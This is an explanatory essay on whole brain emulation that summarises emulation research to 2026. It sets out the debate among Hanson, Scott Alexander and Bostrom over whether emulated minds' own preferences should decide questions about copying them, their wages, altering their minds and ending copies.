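# Whether the stated preferences of emulated minds should govern decisions about them

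## Emulated minds and the wishes they could express

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy a particular human brain into software. The emulation would be a working model of that brain and would behave as the person would, remembering the same childhood and answering questions in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about what a society of emulations might be like, calls them "ems". An older word is "uploads".

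An emulated mind, or em, could say whether it was glad to exist, whether it wanted to be copied, and what it thought of its working hours. Writers disagree about how much those answers should count. Some would let the ems' wishes settle the matter, even where those wishes offend people alive now. Others hold that present people should judge such a future by their own values, since they are deciding whether to create it. Still others would accept a wish only if the em formed it under fair conditions, and some deny that software has any standing to be heard.

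### How a brain would become software

Hanson described the process in the magazine Extropy (1994). Researchers would take a brain apart and identify its small units, such as cells or the synapses between them. They would record the state of each unit and its connections, then build a computer model in which every unit responds to its neighbours as the original did. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to sights, sounds and questions much as the brain did.

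Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulating a mind takes three technologies: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers. He thought none of them was good enough yet, but expected all three to be ready within roughly a century. On this account, nobody needs a theory of how thought works, just as an engineer can make a new computer run an old machine's programs by imitating the old machine, without knowing how those programs work.

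This is also why an em would want things. Hanson said that ems would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" and would keep mostly the same range of desires as humans, including ones that no longer serve any function. The em of a woman who loves her daughter and hates early mornings would also love the daughter and hate early mornings, whether or not it had a body.

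A distinction from neuroscience helps in judging whether an emulated mind could report its desires reliably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by running the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would consult the memory itself, or report that there was none.

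The same presumably applies to the question "Are you glad to exist?" The diary model would give an answer consistent with the diary, while a faithful emulation would answer because of the states that would have led the diarist to answer. The emulation's reply would therefore be evidence of what it wants in about the same way a human's reply is, though politeness and self-deception could distort it as they do human replies.

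Much depends on how faithful the emulation is, though. Hanson expected that most nearly faithful models, which got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. Those failures would be obvious, but a model that came out slightly too cheerful would be much harder to detect, and the error would distort its stated preferences.

It is also uncertain whether an em would feel anything. Hanson granted in 1994 that some people would doubt it, but replied that an em must act as if it feels, so many others would believe it does. Most of the debate about ems' wishes assumes that ems would be conscious, and therefore that the wishes would belong to someone.

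### How far the work has got

No emulation of a human brain exists, and nobody is close to making one. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Human checkers have fully corrected the tracing of 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in that piece. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and guessed that it would occupy something like an entire data centre.

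Work on smaller animals is further along, but it has not produced an emulation either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring map, or connectome, in 1986. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes over 25 years of attempts to simulate the animal, with little success. Some recent models reproduce particular behaviours, but nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposed the worm for a "first actual attempt" at a model built up from molecules, wires and neurons.

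The fruit fly has had the most attention in 2026. In March Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a virtual insect walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and eating. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. About 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, exchange signals with a model body every 15 milliseconds. In a real fly, over a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the body. The model uses a handful of them to set things like speed and direction, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

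Within weeks, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team had attached a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. If a worm's network can drive a fly's legs, a walking fly is weak evidence that anyone has captured a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, more or less agreed, telling the magazine that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

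In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Hobbyists soon made demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined those with available code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells, so modelers must guess those or fit them.

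The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years. Mice are a long way behind. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely mapped so far holds around 120,000. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years for the full map. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the map would cost $7–21 billion. AI has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for small volumes, so the estimate for correction is probably too high now.

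Every claim about what emulated minds would want is a forecast about minds that nobody has observed. It rests on the premise that an emulated mind would be psychologically human, and on reasoning about what humans would do in very unfamiliar circumstances.

### What software makes possible

If a machine can read the state of an em's brain and write it into new hardware while the first em keeps running, there will be two minds with one past. They will then have different experiences and grow apart. Both the original and the copy will remember being the original. A copy needs no childhood or training, so the number of ems could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and somebody would pay for it.

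An em's speed can also be adjusted. Hanson considered an em running about 260 times faster than a human, with a body 7 millimetres tall so that its limbs could keep pace with its thoughts. One calendar day would feel to it like eight and a half months. If someone copied a mind on Monday morning and ran one version at that speed and the other at human speed, the two would differ in age by more than three years by Saturday.

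After an accident to its body and brain, an em could start again from its last saved state. Someone could also pause an em by saving its state and not running it, and the em would notice no gap when restarted. Saved states would also let an experimenter run repeated trials on one mind. The experimenter could alter an em with something like a drug, or with torture, observe the result, then return to the same starting point and try something else. Hanson did not advocate such experiments, but he thought that if they worked, someone somewhere would run them. He also pointed out that torturing an em need not leave any physical trace.

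Emulated minds could also have wishes about deletion. Hanson imagined a copy that takes on a risky venture, runs out of money and faces "eviction" from its brain and body. Many people would call that death. Others, he suggested, might think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made. Losing thirty years is presumably different from losing an hour, and deletion is different again for a copy with no surviving sibling or backup.

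### The decisions at issue

These capacities create choices that human societies have not had to make, or not in this form:

- Whether to allow emulations at all. Hanson foresaw bans on uploading or on copying, and thought that without international agreement a ban would only delay the transition. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research, though not on the ground that emulation itself would be bad. An em's happiness would be no answer to an objection like that.
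- Whom to copy, and how often. In one of Hanson's scenarios, billions of copies of the first few dozen people fill almost every kind of job, so the choice of those few would fix the character of most of the population.
- Working conditions, which for an em include its running speed and its surroundings (physical or virtual) as well as hours and pay.
- Whether anyone may alter an em's mind, for instance to make it more patient or fonder of its work.
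- Ending a copy: who may do it, whether the copy has to agree, and whether a stored backup makes any difference.

For the first of these, and for the earliest cases of the second, the em does not exist yet. The human volunteer can speak, but deferring to the em's wishes means deferring to somebody's prediction of them. With working conditions and endings, there is an em to consult. Alteration raises a different problem, because the mind before the change and the mind after it may give different answers, and the change may be the reason.

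### Four things an em might express

Say an emulated mind drafts contracts for twelve hours a day. If asked how it feels about its situation, it might say that it wants shorter hours. This is a wish about its own treatment, of the kind any employee might express.

An em might also say that its life is worth living, meaning that the life is better for it than no life at all. Hanson gives this judgement a central place. In his example, a contract lawyer who is already an upload is deciding whether to let someone pay for a copy of her, and she might plausibly agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. This test is undemanding, because an em can pass it and still badly want shorter hours.

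Retrospective endorsement is approval, given afterwards, of having been created, copied or changed. It differs from the judgement that one's life is worth living, although the two are easy to confuse, partly because "I'm glad I exist" can express either. If thieves stole a lawyer's emulation file and ran a copy from it, the copy might find its life well worth living and still condemn the theft. Conversely, a miserable em might approve of its own creation because its work supports a cause it loves.

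Finally, the em might have a view of how the world should go, such as that there should be a trillion more ems, or no more at all. This concerns everybody, and an em's special knowledge of its own life gives it no obvious authority over the lives of others. An em could hold almost any combination of these four kinds of wishes. For example, it could without contradiction want shorter hours, think its life worth living, endorse its own creation and vote to ban the creation of more ems.

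In a note, Hanson's 1994 article defines "values" as "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." This broad definition is reasonable for predicting what ems will do, since all of these drive behaviour, but it is less helpful for deciding which of an em's attitudes other people ought to defer to.

### Stated, revealed and informed preference

There is also the matter of how anyone would find out what an em prefers, and three notions of preference recur in the literature.

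A stated preference is what someone says they want when asked. The contract-drafting em tells a survey that it would like to work less.

An observer infers a revealed preference from a choice. For example, if an emulated mind turns down a job with shorter hours and lower pay, the observer concludes that it prefers the money on those terms.

An informed preference is what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly about them. Perhaps the em took its present job, which requires it to run at high speed, without realising that its friends would stay at human speed and that a day's wait for a reply would feel like months. It would have refused the job if it had understood this.

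Economists tend to trust choices over words, and Hanson relies on choices at an important point in his argument. He grants that the most-copied uploads might become poorer per copy, but denies that this would be bad from their point of view. He reasons that their decision to copy themselves would indicate that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents prefer the expense of children to the leisure they could have had without them. The comparison has some force, but a choice ranks only the options that were available, and it reflects the chooser's informed preference only if the chooser had a fair idea of what life as one of the poorer copies would be like.

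## The view that the emulations' own verdict should count most

The case for letting ems judge their own world comes mainly from Hanson and starts with wages. In *If Uploads Come First*, his 1994 essay for Extropy, he works out what would happen to contract lawyers' pay if some were ems.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is an em lawyer who might let somebody pay for a copy of her, provided the copy would find its life worth living. To keep the case simple, he assumes that she doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and that she will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings while the copy starts from scratch. Whether the copy's life would be worth living depends partly on money. Its life passes her test if its wages, plus interest on anything she gives it, would cover some minimum standard of living.

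She needn't give the copy anything, though. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still have enough left to be glad to be alive. The lender could be the original lawyer or an outside investor, and the deal might look more like a joint investment than a simple loan.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an em pays $15,000 a year to run its hardware and repay the loan that bought it. One em, Ruth, thinks a copy of her would find life worth living with $25,000 a year after those costs, so she will agree to a copy whenever the wage is above $40,000. Another em, Dana, is just as good at drafting contracts but thinks a copy of her would need only $5,000, so she will agree whenever the wage is above $20,000. At $100,000 both keep agreeing to copies, and the new lawyers bid the wage down. Ruth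 stops when it reaches $40,000, while Dana continues until it is about $20,000.

Hanson allows that most ems might find this idea appalling and refuse to reason as Ruth and Dana do, but that wouldn't change the result. It requires only that a few ems accept the reasoning (enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high) and that nobody stops them by force. The wage should then fall quickly to near the lowest that any one of them would accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of that one em. Many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs even though there were more contract lawyers than ever. To use invented figures again, suppose clients would hire 1,000 lawyers at $100,000 each, or 10,000 at $20,000. Total pay would double, from $100 million to $200 million, while each lawyer earned a fifth as much.

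Hanson then drops the assumption that the lawyer is neutral about having copies. She would presumably like the company and dislike the competition, which would raise or lower her threshold but not remove it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) roughly estimates wages across the whole economy. Once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities.

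### Why poorer copies might not mind

In the invented numbers, an em lawyer used to have $85,000 a year to live on, and ten now have $5,000 each. Hanson denies that this is bad from the copies' point of view. One of Dana's later copies could never have had $85,000 a year, because without the expansion that brought the wage down, it would not have existed. It also has Dana's mind, so it will presumably apply the standard she applied when she said yes. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson writes that most ems would remember agreeing beforehand to the purpose they now serve, and so would feel more grateful to exist than humans do.

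Poverty would also be physically milder for an em. It need not involve hunger, exhaustion, sickness or grime, and an em on a tiny income could spend its evenings in a beautiful virtual house. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued on these grounds that having a low wage is nothing like being a slave. Another replied that such comforts would last only where they didn't distract from work, because ems indifferent to them would get the jobs.

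The argument works reasonably well for Dana's last copies, but it fails for some of the other lawyers. Ruth made several copies when the wage was $70,000, believing that each would have at least $25,000 to live on. Each now has $5,000. By Ruth's standard their lives are not worth living, and neither she nor they chose this. Hanson writes about the wages an em *expects*, so a more far-sighted Ruth would have predicted the fall and refused to make the copies. But then his claim about what the copies' choice indicates holds only for ems who can forecast wages well in a labour market unlike any that has existed.

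The wage also depends on whoever cares least about a copy's prospects. Hanson's lawyer asks whether the copy would be glad to be alive, but another participant in the *Superintelligence* discussion pointed out that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy, because they don't identify with it.

And there is something odd about where the wage settles. If it falls until a copy would only just prefer existing to not existing, then the profession ends up with 10,000 lawyers whose lives are, by their own reckoning, barely worth living. Each says yes when asked, but only just. Hanson's essay contains the materials for a reply, because he distinguishes two floors under wages. One is set by values: the wage stops falling when almost no capable em thinks a copy worth making. The other is set by subsistence: the wage stops falling when ems on any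 less would work so badly that they couldn't earn even that. Suppose nobody can do a lawyer's work on less than $5,000, but Dana would have been content with $1,000. Then subsistence stops the fall, and her copies have a comfortable margin by their own standards. Hanson expected ems like Dana to become dominant, because copying favours people who value life even when it is hard. (Whether that makes their contentment less trustworthy is a separate dispute.)

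### Parents who disown their children

Hanson knows that many readers are repelled by this world. His reply, in a blog post called *On Disowning Descendants*, starts from parents who disown a child for betraying their values. He says it makes sense for parents to watch for betrayal if they have values that a child could deeply betray, but he thinks they should study the child carefully before disowning the child. A father about to disown his son for refusing to fight in a war should ask whether patriotism is really one of his core values, or an opinion he picked up in support of something deeper. Hanson says the same of parents whose child goes to work for a cigarette manufacturer.

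Hanson asks critics of the em era to take similar care by looking at it in some detail from a typical resident's point of view, finding out what ems enjoy and are proud of, and listening to what ems would say against the present era. He adds that the em era might contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living, and might be far better at preventing civilisation's extinction. If a critic does all this and still wants to disown these descendants, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

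This advice is much weaker than deference because it only concerns what to do before reaching a verdict. Someone could follow it scrupulously, read *The Age of Em* closely and still campaign for a ban. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he was not trying to recommend the em world and that it wasn't his job to make anyone like it. He hoped, at most, that readers might find it less bad than they had thought and appreciate some of the ems' concerns.

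The comparison with parents is also strained in two ways. Parents can talk to their child, whereas critics of the em era can study only forecasts, chiefly Hanson's, and as Fitch noted, Hanson puts the odds that his is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. Also, a disowned child goes on living, but if people successfully reject the em era, there will be no ems. That arguably makes a careless rejection worse than a careless disowning, which is a point in Hanson's favour.

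An appeal to parental feeling won't persuade readers who don't accept that ems would be their descendants in any sense that matters. In the book's last chapter, *Finale*, Hanson reports that more than 150 people commented on drafts. He says the most common complaint, counting people who declined to read a draft, was probably "who cares?" Many people couldn't see why they should want to know about the lives of anyone but themselves, their children or their grandchildren.

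### Foragers, farmers and industrial people

Hanson's answer draws on history. He divides the human past into eras of foraging, farming and industry, and says that when people from neighbouring eras have lived side by side, the older culture has often despised the newer one. Foragers strongly criticised farmers, and farmers strongly criticised industrial life. In the interview with Fitch, he imagined telling a farmer, just before the industrial revolution, what was coming. If the farmer thinks of his children as farmers by nature, the news is terrible, because they will lose the best land, the wealth and the status. But he could also send them to the city to learn the new ways. Hanson thinks people now have the same choice about whether to count ems among their descendants.

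Hanson also has a theory about why each era dislikes the next. He thinks values change more because people adapt to new circumstances than because of moral progress, which is how modern readers explain their distaste for their farming ancestors' views on slavery, war and marriage. On his account, farming societies used religion and social pressure to make people keep farmers' habits, and industrial wealth has since let people drift back towards the easier attitudes of foragers. Ems would be poor again, so he expects them to value work, order, hierarchy and religion more, and leisure and variety less. They might disapprove of industrial-era tastes much as a farmer would disapprove of a rich idler's.

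If this history is right, revulsion at the em era is weak evidence against it, because people would probably feel revulsion at whatever came next. But the same history also makes the ems' approval very weak evidence in the era's favor. Hanson begins the *Introduction* with a line from Herodotus saying that everybody thinks his own customs the best. If that is true, ems will think so too, whether or not they are right.

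The foragers may not have been wrong, either. Hanson expects modern readers to shudder at farmers' attitudes to slavery and inequality, but a forager might have objected to those attitudes at the time. To show that critics of a coming era are usually mistaken, he would need a way of judging eras that doesn't simply favour whoever is alive to judge them.

### How Hanson would evaluate the em era

Hanson takes up that problem in the chapter *Choices*. He begins with how most people seem to judge distant futures when asked about them, which is by whether future people will be warm and moral, though he suspects that such answers are partly for show. He thinks ems do well by this standard, because employers would favour agreeable and conscientious workers, and most ems would be 50 or older in subjective years, an age at which people lie less and commit fewer crimes.

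Hanson's other main standard is the utilitarian one of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He thinks the em world does well here too, because productive people are happier. He also considers humans, who would get rich fast but would no longer be the centre of attention. He lists ways in which the em economy would probably fall short by an economist's standards: ems would run too fast, cities would not be dense enough, and negotiation would cost too much.

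The ems' own verdict has a rather limited role in his evaluation. Each em decides whether its own life is worth living, and the utilitarian adds up the answers. Present people decide what counts as warm and moral, and the sum doesn't require anyone to accept an em's opinion about religion, hierarchy or how many more ems there should be.

The premise about happiness needs more support than Hanson's one clause gives it. Productive people today may be happier because success brings them money and choices, and an em whose whole profession works for near-subsistence pay would have little of either. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thought it unclear whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Employers would probably select for people who like work, and ems would escape some present causes of misery, such as injury. But it is uncertain how much happiness helps anyone work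 harder. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* argues more confidently that everything known about knowledge work is evidence against the idea that suffering workers would outperform happy ones. That seems right about severe suffering, but Fitch picked out a passage of *The Age of Em* in which moderate stress makes workers most productive, and a cheerful em would find it hard to undercut a mildly anxious one that met its deadlines.

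### Three grounds for deference

Hanson's writings suggest at least three reasons for giving weight to what emulations think: they know their own lives better than outsiders do, their lives are theirs to decide about, and their wants count as much as anybody's and are far more numerous. These reasons are easy to confuse, but each supports deference on a different set of questions.

The argument from knowledge is convincing but limited. Early ems would remember being human, and Hanson thinks that most later ones might at least remember a human childhood, so they could compare the two ways of living from experience, which nobody alive today can do. If a thousand ems who remembered both said that virtual offices were pleasant, a human who found the idea dismal should probably change his mind. But knowing what em life is like wouldn't tell them what humans would lose if there were a trillion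 more ems.

Hanson has also argued that disputes between generations arise partly from "moral arrogance", in which at least one side overestimates how well it knows what is best. Peter (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, agreed that this explains some, but not all, of the disagreement over how far people should constrain their descendants to resemble them. Two generations could agree on every fact about em life and still want different things. The ems could also be guilty of moral arrogance as easily as their critics.

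The idea that people should decide about their own lives doesn't depend on their knowing best. Most people accept that a competent adult may take a job that her friends think is bad for her, even if the friends are right. If ems have the standing of adults, they should likewise decide their own working hours, their running speed and how they retire. Hanson expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide, and where they did, an em's decision to carry on would be some evidence that it found its life worth living. But that right isn't guaranteed, and he regards em slavery as possible, though not very profitable when wages are so low.

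The right to run one's own life gives much less support to the choice that drives Hanson's story. When the contract lawyer agrees to be copied, she decides whether somebody else will exist and how poor they will be. She also lowers the pay of every other contract lawyer. It would take a separate argument to show that her right covers any of this.

Hanson expects billions of ems and perhaps trillions. With a trillion ems and ten billion humans, humans would make up about one per cent of the population, and if every mind's wants count equally, humans' wants would nearly always be outweighed. The imbalance is even greater if minds are weighted by how much they experience, because Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human and lives through nearly three subjective years in a day.

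*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* connects this with an old objection to utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of extra lives, which would produce similar results. Ems would be a practical way to supply those lives.

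A utilitarian can accept that conclusion, but using the numbers to justify creating the ems in the first place is harder to accept. The trillion wants exist only if people create the ems, so counting them in favour means justifying the decision by preferences that it would itself produce. Total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the world as possible, can avoid this by saying that good lives are worth adding whether or not anyone already wants to live them. But then they rely on a theory about which worlds are best, and the ems' wishes are only evidence of how well their lives are going.

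Hanson notices a related problem in politics. He thinks one vote per em would work badly, and as Fitch put it in their interview, such a rule would just encourage people to produce cheap, low-functioning ems. Anyone who proposed to settle moral questions by counting ems' preferences would have to explain why people couldn't sway that count in the same way.

The reasons for giving the emulations' verdict the most weight can also conflict. Suppose an emulated surgeon wants to retire, but millions of patients want her to continue. She knows best how tired she is, and if she has the right to decide about her own life, she may stop. But if everyone's preferences count, she might have to keep working for another century.

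### Peace and law instead of shared values

Hanson also argues that if people today can live at peace with their descendants, it matters much less whether the two share values. If he is right, much of this is less pressing. He made the case in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful artificial mind with the wrong values would probably bring disaster by human standards. Chalmers was writing about artificial minds in general, but Hanson's answer covers strangers of any kind. He made the point about descendants in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, where he said that their worries about AI depended little on how artificial those descendants would be.

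He finds three reasons people fear strangers. One is an inherited dread of people who look and talk differently, which made sense when peace depended on knowing everybody personally. Trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common, as long as each side can predict the other and translate its language.

Another worry is that strangers may get rich and outbid one's children for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. This gets worse when the strangers have similar values, because they compete for the same things. Rich strangers who prefer the mountains do little harm to someone who wants the sea. Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property rights would protect the survival of one's descendants, though not necessarily their views.

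The last fear is of war and theft. Hanson takes it seriously, but says that large groups avoid war mostly because they can make commitments and monitor what others do, and that fellow feeling helps little. He later added that he wasn't claiming that values make no difference, only that obsessing over them distracts people from better precautions. He wanted humans and strange new minds to live intermingled, so that alliances would cut across the divide, and to use the same institutions within each group as between them. In 1994 he had recommended much the same for ems. He wrote that short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall. He warned against banishing ems to space or treating them as property.

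*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* partly disagrees. Trading with the whole world economy is good, but it would be far better if the world economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please you. Shared values would therefore be better than trade in principle, if sharing them means caring about each other's good. In practice, outsiders can check whether a powerful mind obeys a simple rule much more easily than they can check what it wants. That is a good reason to rely on law, and it would apply to ems who consciously controlled their faces and reports.

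Hanson's proposal addresses people's fears about what ems might do to them. It does little to answer the objection that a world of workaholics would be a poor use of the future even if nobody stole anything. That objection is about the ems' lives, which well-enforced property law would not change.

The law would also depend on who votes. A reader commenting under *Seek Peace, Not Values* pointed out that large numbers of people with different values produce political outcomes one dislikes, and asked how Hanson would feel about socially conservative robots opposed to free markets. Ems would greatly outnumber humans, and Hanson thinks that votes weighted by speed might suit them, which would leave a human with about a thousandth of a typical em's vote. He hopes humans would be safe, as retirees are now, because ems would rely on the same laws that protected humans' savings. This would give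 humans some protection against outright theft, but less against taxes. In the Extropy essay, Hanson's advice to politicians under pressure was to tax ems rather than ban them and give the money to the humans who would otherwise lose out, though he conceded in a note that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. An em majority could reverse the payments.

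## The view that we should judge by our own values

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) argued in *Book Review: Age of Em* that a world of cheerful workaholics would waste the future, although he recommended the book.

Alexander grants Hanson that the ems would have little crime and full employment, and that they would be happy working eighteen hours a day because employers had copied people who like working that much. He admits that such a world is hard to argue against on utilitarian grounds, and that his traditionalist ancestors would have been just as horrified by the present. But he objects that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, and that people care about more than material security. He asks whether someone can concede that their values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them whatever it takes.

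Unlike most people who defend their values, Alexander doesn't claim that his are correct. He has already said that they are an accident of when he was born, so it is no use raising this as an objection.

Alexander is also annoyed by people who reason that their ancestors were wrong to oppose racial equality and secularism, that they themselves are wiser, and that they therefore approve in advance of whatever values come next. He thinks they manage this by picturing only values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about an ordinary spacefaring future in which rape was legal and people thought it bigoted to object. Readers were furious with the author for even speculating about it. People who reject the future values that sound bad to them have not approved of whatever comes next. He credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even people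 who say changes in values don't upset them.

### An economy with nobody left to serve

Alexander's greatest fear is about something some way beyond the em era. He takes the idea from the writer Nick Land, though he is not sure he has read Land correctly, and illustrates it with a company that makes batteries for electric cars.

At first everyone involved wants something other than batteries. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a program that searches for better designs, and the chief executive with another program. Each replacement raises profits. Later, banks that lend in order to grow replace the shareholders who wanted yachts, and the batteries go into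 lorries carrying raw materials between other companies of the same kind. No single step looks like a mistake from inside the company, but if every company goes this way, the economy could still open mines and perhaps colonise planets without doing so for anyone. Alexander calls the result the Ascended Economy.

Alexander places the em world partway between today's economy and that one. Ems with leisure time come first, then ems without any, then ems whose minds have been altered to make them work better. He expects the last stage to arrive quickly. Hanson had written that many productive ems might accept changes that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander replies that he can already do that with enough Paxil, an antidepressant, and predicts it will happen about ten minutes after the em era begins.

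Stimulants worry him more. Drugs such as Adderall focus the mind on a task, and the main limits on their use are addiction and damage to health. An em has no body to damage, and its employer could restart it from a backup if its mind went wrong. The employer could also confine the effect to whichever part of the brain was useful. If an em drafting contracts began to wonder about philosophy, her employer could raise the dose instead of dismissing her.

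Alexander also considers wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Ems who controlled their own reward centres would no longer need leisure. If their employers controlled them instead, Alexander thinks the ems' condition would be more abject than slavery. Workers who were also given the stimulants might never have, or want to have, a thought about anything but the task. He writes that such ems would be "effectively inhuman" and would not fall in love.

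That phrase could mean that the em would process contracts without experiencing anything, or that it would feel intense satisfaction at every finished clause. A utilitarian could welcome the second possibility, and Alexander half admits this when he says that the best version would be a weak form of a universe converted into pure pleasure. He doesn't want that either. He says he isn't sure what it would mean for these ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. So his objection doesn't depend on the ems being miserable, and asking them whether they were content wouldn't answer it.

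### Hanson on the uses of a wandering mind

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*. He thinks Alexander has the forager's preference for leisure and sees value only in creatures that have sex, free time and thoughts unconnected with work. He finds this ironic because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson says many copies of Alexander, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

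Hanson's main argument is that repairing or repurposing human habits and mental abilities is usually more efficient than discarding them, since they exist because they helped people's ancestors compete. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but sometimes notices a hidden problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate relationships and play office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. Hanson adds that most of the people society celebrates today are workaholics, so he can't believe most of us would find no value in ems who resemble them.

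This is fairly persuasive as a forecast about the first ems. A lawyer who couldn't have a stray thought would be a bad one, because she would draft the clause in front of her perfectly but never wonder what would happen if the client's business partner died. Hanson is less fair about what Alexander values. The inventor at the good end of Alexander's range may well work all hours, but Alexander objects to a worker who can't want anything else. People who admire an overworked surgeon usually admire her partly because she cares about her patients, and they assume she could have gone home.

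Hanson also does not address the later part of Alexander's range. He confines his confidence to the early em era, and says that he is offering no long-term assurances and that it is reasonable to worry about what will be lost. He argues that breaks and friendships survive because they are profitable. If somebody found an alteration that did the same work as a wandering mind more cheaply, this reason for keeping wandering minds would disappear. A commenter on Hanson's post described how that might happen. An em that does the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, and if its copies paid 5% of their wages to the researchers who had altered it, the researchers would collect 5% of the industry's wages. Many people would look for such alterations. Hanson also does not answer the case of the employer with access to the reward centre.

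### What competition could remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had much the same worry twelve years before Alexander. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questions the belief that evolution, having led from microbes to people, will keep leading somewhere good. He thinks the record so far is weak evidence for this. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone could think about the matter. Everyone who did think about it would still be living on one of the lucky planets, looking back on a long history of progress. Even if the progress wasn't luck, the conditions that produced it may not last.

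Bostrom describes two ways in which things could go wrong while minds and technology continued to grow more complex. In one, uploads start to hire out parts of their own thinking. An upload might rent an arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic, then a language module, and later an executive module that reads its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads that still did everything themselves would gradually lose out. Eventually there might be a brilliant and wealthy civilisation with no conscious being in it. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations, which contain clever people but presumably feel nothing themselves. He would consider this a disaster because nobody would be left to benefit, not because machines had replaced biological humans.

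In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, art, friendship, games and the like become rare or disappear. People enjoy these things because enjoying them once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, success may come instead from unbroken drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Hanson's point about useful habits applies here too, and Bostrom considered a similar idea. One evolutionary explanation of dancing and joking is that they advertise qualities that are hard to see directly, as a peacock's tail does. If so, they might survive among uploads for the same reason. Bostrom doubts this, because uploads reproduce by copying and so don't need to attract a mate. An auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as a bank now asks for statements instead of judging customers by their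 watches. Displays can also be wasteful, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom also says that human-sized bundles of abilities might be the efficient way to build a mind, but that this may be true only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a module or send large amounts of data directly to another brain. He sees no strong reason to expect either scenario or to rule it out. That seems right, and it is enough to show that the minds that win a competition don't necessarily deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would not be good.

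The scenarios pose a problem for anyone who would rely only on the emulations' own judgement. The mindless modules can't judge anything, so none of them would object. The drudges may even approve of their lives, since competition would have multiplied the minds least bothered by drudgery. Bostrom can condemn both worlds because he asks whether people now would favour them after reflection.

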